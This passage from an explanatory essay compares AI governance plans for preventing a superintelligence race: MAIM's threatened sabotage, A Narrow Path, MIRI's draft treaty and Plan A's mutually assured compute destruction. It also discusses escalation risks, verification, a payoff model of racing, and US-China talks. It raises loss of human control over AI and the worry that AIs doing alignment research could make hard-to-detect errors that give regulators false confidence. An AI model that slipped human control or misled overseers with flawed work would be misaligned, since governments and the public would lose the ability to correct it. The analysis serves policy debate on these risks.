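MIRI thinks the plan for transparency is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But a state that threatens to act when its rival crosses a red line must already be able to detect the crossing. MIRI thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening targets not clearly linked to dangerous AI, which a rival would resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later, as states came to prefer them to an unrestrained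 race. That could work while AI companies remain easy to spy on, but would work less well once they took security seriously.

### Hidden projects and sabotage that only delays

Governments could also put AI out of saboteurs' reach. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state might move its chips underground or spread training over many sites. Delaney's more optimistic commenter also worries about efficiency gains, because at current rates a $1 billion training run would cost about $4 million five years later, and a government could hide the necessary chips much more easily.

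Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money that a state could have spent on AI. They add that a state that hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of the paper suggested that a state could threaten a large underground data centre before its rival finished building it. These answers apply to giant, conspicuous data centres but not to a secret project that needs few chips, because rivals would not know which site to threaten.

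Much American security advice from 2026 also favors protecting American AI from sabotage over accepting mutual vulnerability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for the United States to deter sabotage of its AI by committing to specific responses, including economic sanctions. Mazarr wants the country to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. If the United States took this advice, China might see the defensive measures as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say rivals should interpret hardening this way when it is combined with a refusal to negotiate.

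Even if the sabotage succeeds, the victim can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy and rebuild its data centres. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

MIRI explains the difficulty by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Denial is usually less dangerous, but sabotage that only delays a project does not deny it. A state that wanted a stronger threat would have to turn to punishment and attack targets other than AI. In a related point that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state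 loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. Even a state set on racing would have to divert resources to defence. That state would also have a reason to choose safer methods if rivals reserved their harshest threats for the most dangerous ones, such as a recursion. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime with better verification. This is a sensible case for MAIM as a way to gain time, but it is more modest than the claim that no power would dare to try to build superintelligence. They also make the stronger claim that, in practice, a state would not race at all costs if it expected rivals to respond this way.

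### Escalation to war

Hendrycks and Khoja's case for the larger claim depends on fear of what might follow the first attack, which is also critics' greatest worry. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival can deter the sabotage itself. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Disabling one leading project would take fewer strikes than crippling an industry, but the industry could then start another project.

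Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence, because the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor. They accept that few people regard building a superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect this to change, just as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their main reply is that states will feel driven to attack with or without MAIM. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. A known escalation ladder would at least give governments chances to stop.

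Mazarr expects this urge to attack to be weaker. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. In that case, no single moment would offer one country total dominance, and a doctrine of sabotage would create a danger of war where little existed. Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive if a recursion can turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one. METR's later evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes a sudden change somewhat more plausible, but it does not show that faster research would quickly lead to military power.

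### Proposed changes

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and protect its AI industry and wider society. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not try to restrict the pace of AI. Both proposals would give a state less reason to fear its rival's AI, but neither would stop a country from building a superintelligence that nobody could control.

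MIRI would keep the threat of sabotage but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to see than a change in how much research an AI does by itself. Rivals would also have more time to respond, because a country that has not yet assembled the chips is further from superintelligence than one where AI already improves AI by itself. But states would have to forestall advanced AI development altogether, which would delay some of its benefits.

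## Choosing between the plans or combining them

If rivals threatened every large concentration of AI chips, as MIRI suggests, they would be enforcing something close to the compute limits in *A Narrow Path*. The plans would still differ over who sets the limit and what happens to a state that crosses it.

| | *A Narrow Path* | *Superintelligence Strategy* (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Superintelligence for about 20 years, and AIs that improve other AIs | Nothing by law, but rivals may attack a project that threatens dominance or loss of control |
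| Who decides | National regulators, courts and an international commission | Each great power for itself |
| How others find a violation | Licences, inspections and chip monitoring | Spying and satellites, with inspections perhaps later |
| What follows | Regulators halt the work and prosecute; members sanction states | A warning, then covert sabotage, then open attack |
| If one great power stays out | Members sanction it, with few stronger measures short of war | Rivals can still threaten its projects |
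| How it ends | Researchers learn to build powerful AI that people can control | States move to a regime with better verification; no fixed date |

MAIM is better suited to dealing with a great power that refuses to cooperate, but *A Narrow Path* is clearer about what the extra time is for.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because they doubt that rival powers would keep to it. ControlAI's researchers are just as pessimistic about rivalry without a treaty. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (December 2025), they expect a race between superpowers to end with one power dominating the rest, a trailing power starting a war to prevent that, or people losing control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear all three outcomes too, but they would use the prospect of an attack to discourage racing, while ControlAI considers such an attack one of the disasters that a treaty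 should prevent.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the general approaches, a worldwide halt and a regime of threatened sabotage, but don't compare the two documents directly. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt and medium under threatened sabotage, and the risk of war as low under a halt and high under threatened sabotage. They rate the risk of misuse as low and the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium under both approaches. The ratings are their own judgements, and Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which favours a halt. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to set up, whereas threatened sabotage needs little cooperation. A government could accept every rating and still choose threatened sabotage because it thought a halt unattainable.

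They don't treat the choice as permanent. One of their research questions is how states could move from threatened sabotage to a verified agreement, perhaps by sharing AI's benefits or making believable promises not to attack. They also want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means of halting AI development, before deciding whether to use it.

### When racing pays

Both plans try to make a race for superintelligence a bad bet. Suppose others catch and stop a racing state with probability *q*, the state gains *B* if it wins and loses *L* if it is stopped, and holding back is worth zero. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* on average, which is positive when *q* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

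| Prize and penalty | *B* | *L* | Racing pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize, small loss | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Large prize, large loss | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Smaller prize, small loss | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Smaller prize, large loss | 4 | 10 | 29% |

*A Narrow Path* mainly affects *q*, through licences, inspectors and limits on data centres. Sanctions would increase *L*. The plan would also reduce *B* if it convinced leaders that whoever won a race to superintelligence would probably lose control of it.

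MAIM raises *q* by keeping AI projects open to spies and saboteurs, and raises *L* by threatening consequences worse than losing the project. It does less to lower *B*, although there is less to win when a rival keeps up in AI.

A state that suspects its rival is already racing has more reason to race, because holding back would put it at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is *D*, racing is worthwhile while *q* is below (*B* + *D*)/(*B* + *L*). With *B* and *L* both at 10 and *D* at 5, the limit rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Good verification therefore makes cheats easier to catch and also gives an honest government less reason to fear that it is falling behind.

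The arithmetic also supports combining the plans. A treaty that shrank the prize to 4, backed by a threat that raised the loss to 10, would deter a state even if others had only a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. The illustration leaves out what the others would lose by carrying out their threat.

### A treaty backed by force

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a halt with a threat of force. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

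Owners would also have to keep any group of top-end chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 running at full speed would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore easily exceed the monitoring threshold, while a forbidden run would take a long time or many more chips.

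As AI algorithms become more efficient, those two years would produce a more capable model. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms, which goes well beyond the rule in *A Narrow Path* against AIs improving AIs. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but proposes it because the compute needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them.

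The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them still worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Members would have to help with reasonable measures, or at least not obstruct them.

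This is preventive sabotage with a shared rule about when to use it, and the draft treaty includes a process for settling disputes first. These terms give a smaller country fair warning. The threat is less convincing against the United States or China, because attacking either would carry the same danger of war as under MAIM. Yet the treaty needs both countries, since MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

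The halt has no fixed length. MIRI suggests ending it when researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls against misuse. Any further development might then take place in a single project under worldwide monitoring.

The design may already be less effective than when it was proposed. It focuses on preventing the training of dangerous models, but MIRI warned that once an AI could automate much of AI research, governments would also need to control how people used it. These controls would require much more intrusive inspection. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research, so a treaty signed now might need some of those controls from the start.

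### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario built around their recommendation, Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike MIRI, Kokotajlo and colleagues would let AI keep improving to roughly the level of top human experts, then hold it there until researchers were very confident that they could make stronger AI safe.

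The deal would ban rapid, AI-driven improvement of AI. Companies would publish what happens in their research data centres, including their training methods, so that rival firms and foreign governments could spot dangerous work almost immediately. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. In the illustration, publication raises *q*, and having many companies at the frontier lowers *B*.

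Daniel Kokotajlo described the enforcement mechanism, mutually assured compute destruction, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded later that month. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its in a country such as Canada. Each could then seize or destroy the other's data centres without firing missiles at the other's cities. Only compute built after the deal would be at risk, because the purpose is to return both countries roughly to where they started.

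Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. It repairs two of MAIM's weaknesses, because a government would know far more about its rival's work than spies could tell it, and would have a way to stop that work that both sides had accepted in advance. But it requires an extraordinary amount of cooperation. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because Canada is easy for the United States to attack. If Canada refused, Kokotajlo would look for another host, and he expects some countries to welcome the money and influence.

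*A Narrow Path* and MIRI's draft both say more than Plan A about who would rule on a disputed project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute but has no real procedure for making decisions. Kokotajlo's own example in the 80,000 Hours interview illustrates the problem. A Chinese company starts developing AIs that keep learning on the job, and the United States considers this dangerous but the Chinese regulator disagrees. The United States would protest and perhaps impose tariffs, but it would destroy China's compute only if it were frightened enough to accept losing its own. The red line would therefore depend on how frightened each government was at the time, much as it does under MAIM.

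Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would still see about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Why not shut everything down?

One of those alternatives is a full shutdown of AI development, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Kokotajlo objects mainly that a shutdown would not last. When it broke down, development would resume at full speed, and researchers would have had less help from advanced AI in the meantime. He also worries that a secret project would eventually overtake everyone during a complete halt, whereas open projects could stay ahead of it if they kept moving. And AI at the level of human experts could make people much richer while remaining, he thinks, weak enough to control.

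He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable. He thinks nobody can predict what will be politically possible after a few more years of AI progress.

Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that it would work as written. In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he expects people to continue anyway. He still sees some value in trying, because Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

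Much therefore depends on how much people could trust AI to help with alignment. If expert-level AIs did honest research, they could achieve more in several years than humans could in decades, and stopping before building them would waste the time a treaty provided. If their mistakes were hard to detect, they might give governments false confidence. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous.

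### The danger of stockpiled compute

Plan A also lets countries accumulate compute that would make a race much faster if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence recursion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would make it about 25 times faster by 2033, and four would make it about 600 times faster by 2040. A recursion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

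The collapse would also end restrictions on any algorithms that companies had published but governments had judged too dangerous to use. More countries and companies would have enough compute to try building superintelligence.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. Forethought accepts that if an ordinary race is 99 per cent likely to cause extinction, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if the risk is only 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence recursion, a failed deal could leave the world in much greater danger than no deal.

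Compute destruction is supposed to prevent this, but a government might take days to detect cheating and decide what to do. By then the cheater could have finished, or copied its best model to another site. Forethought worries most that the other side would not go through with the destruction. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under MAD, but under Plan A it could stop China from destroying American data centres when it should, because the United States would destroy China's in return. As factories and robots came to depend on AI, they would have to be targets too, and carrying out the threat would wreck most of both economies.

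The racing illustration shows how much a rival government's hesitation could matter. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations, but the rival would act on only half of those. The chance of stopping a violation would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. Racing would be worthwhile even with the loss set at 10, because deterring it would require a chance of at least 50 per cent.

Kokotajlo replies that the sacrifice is meant to be large, so that no government destroys compute over a trade dispute. He expects a government to accept it if the alternative is complete disempowerment. He concedes that if a future American president announced a plan for safe superintelligence that other countries thought would probably work, they might be too timid to stop it. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have had years to study the risks. His answer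 is reasonable for a project that everyone can see and debate, but weaker for a secret attempt to build superintelligence in days.

Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked whether it was real.

A less drastic remedy is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, states that wanted to race would first have to build more compute. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with this version, though he prefers his own. One argument for his plan is that governments can destroy data centres but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Another is that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of existing ones to defeat existing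 safety methods. Plentiful compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text people can read.

Forethought answers that governments could start with software and add hardware later, while reversing that order would require demolishing extremely valuable data centres. This favours starting with software, if governments can stop new algorithms from leaking to secret projects.

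Plan A would also bring China close to the United States in compute and algorithms, so China would be better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. But *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual agreement. American negotiators therefore face a dilemma, because offering China enough equality to make a deal acceptable would also make the deal's collapse more dangerous for the United States.

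### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk, but about much less than this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

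US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

A treaty like MIRI's or the one in *A Narrow Path* would need limits on training, a shared count of chips, and inspectors with access to data centres. Plan A would need all of that and published research. The two governments have announced none of these.

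The incident channel and the dialogue are closer to what MAIM needs. The channel could help a government find out whether a failure in its data centres was an accident or an attack, and officials could use the dialogue to explain which AI projects they would not tolerate. Neither side's public account of the November talks named any such project.
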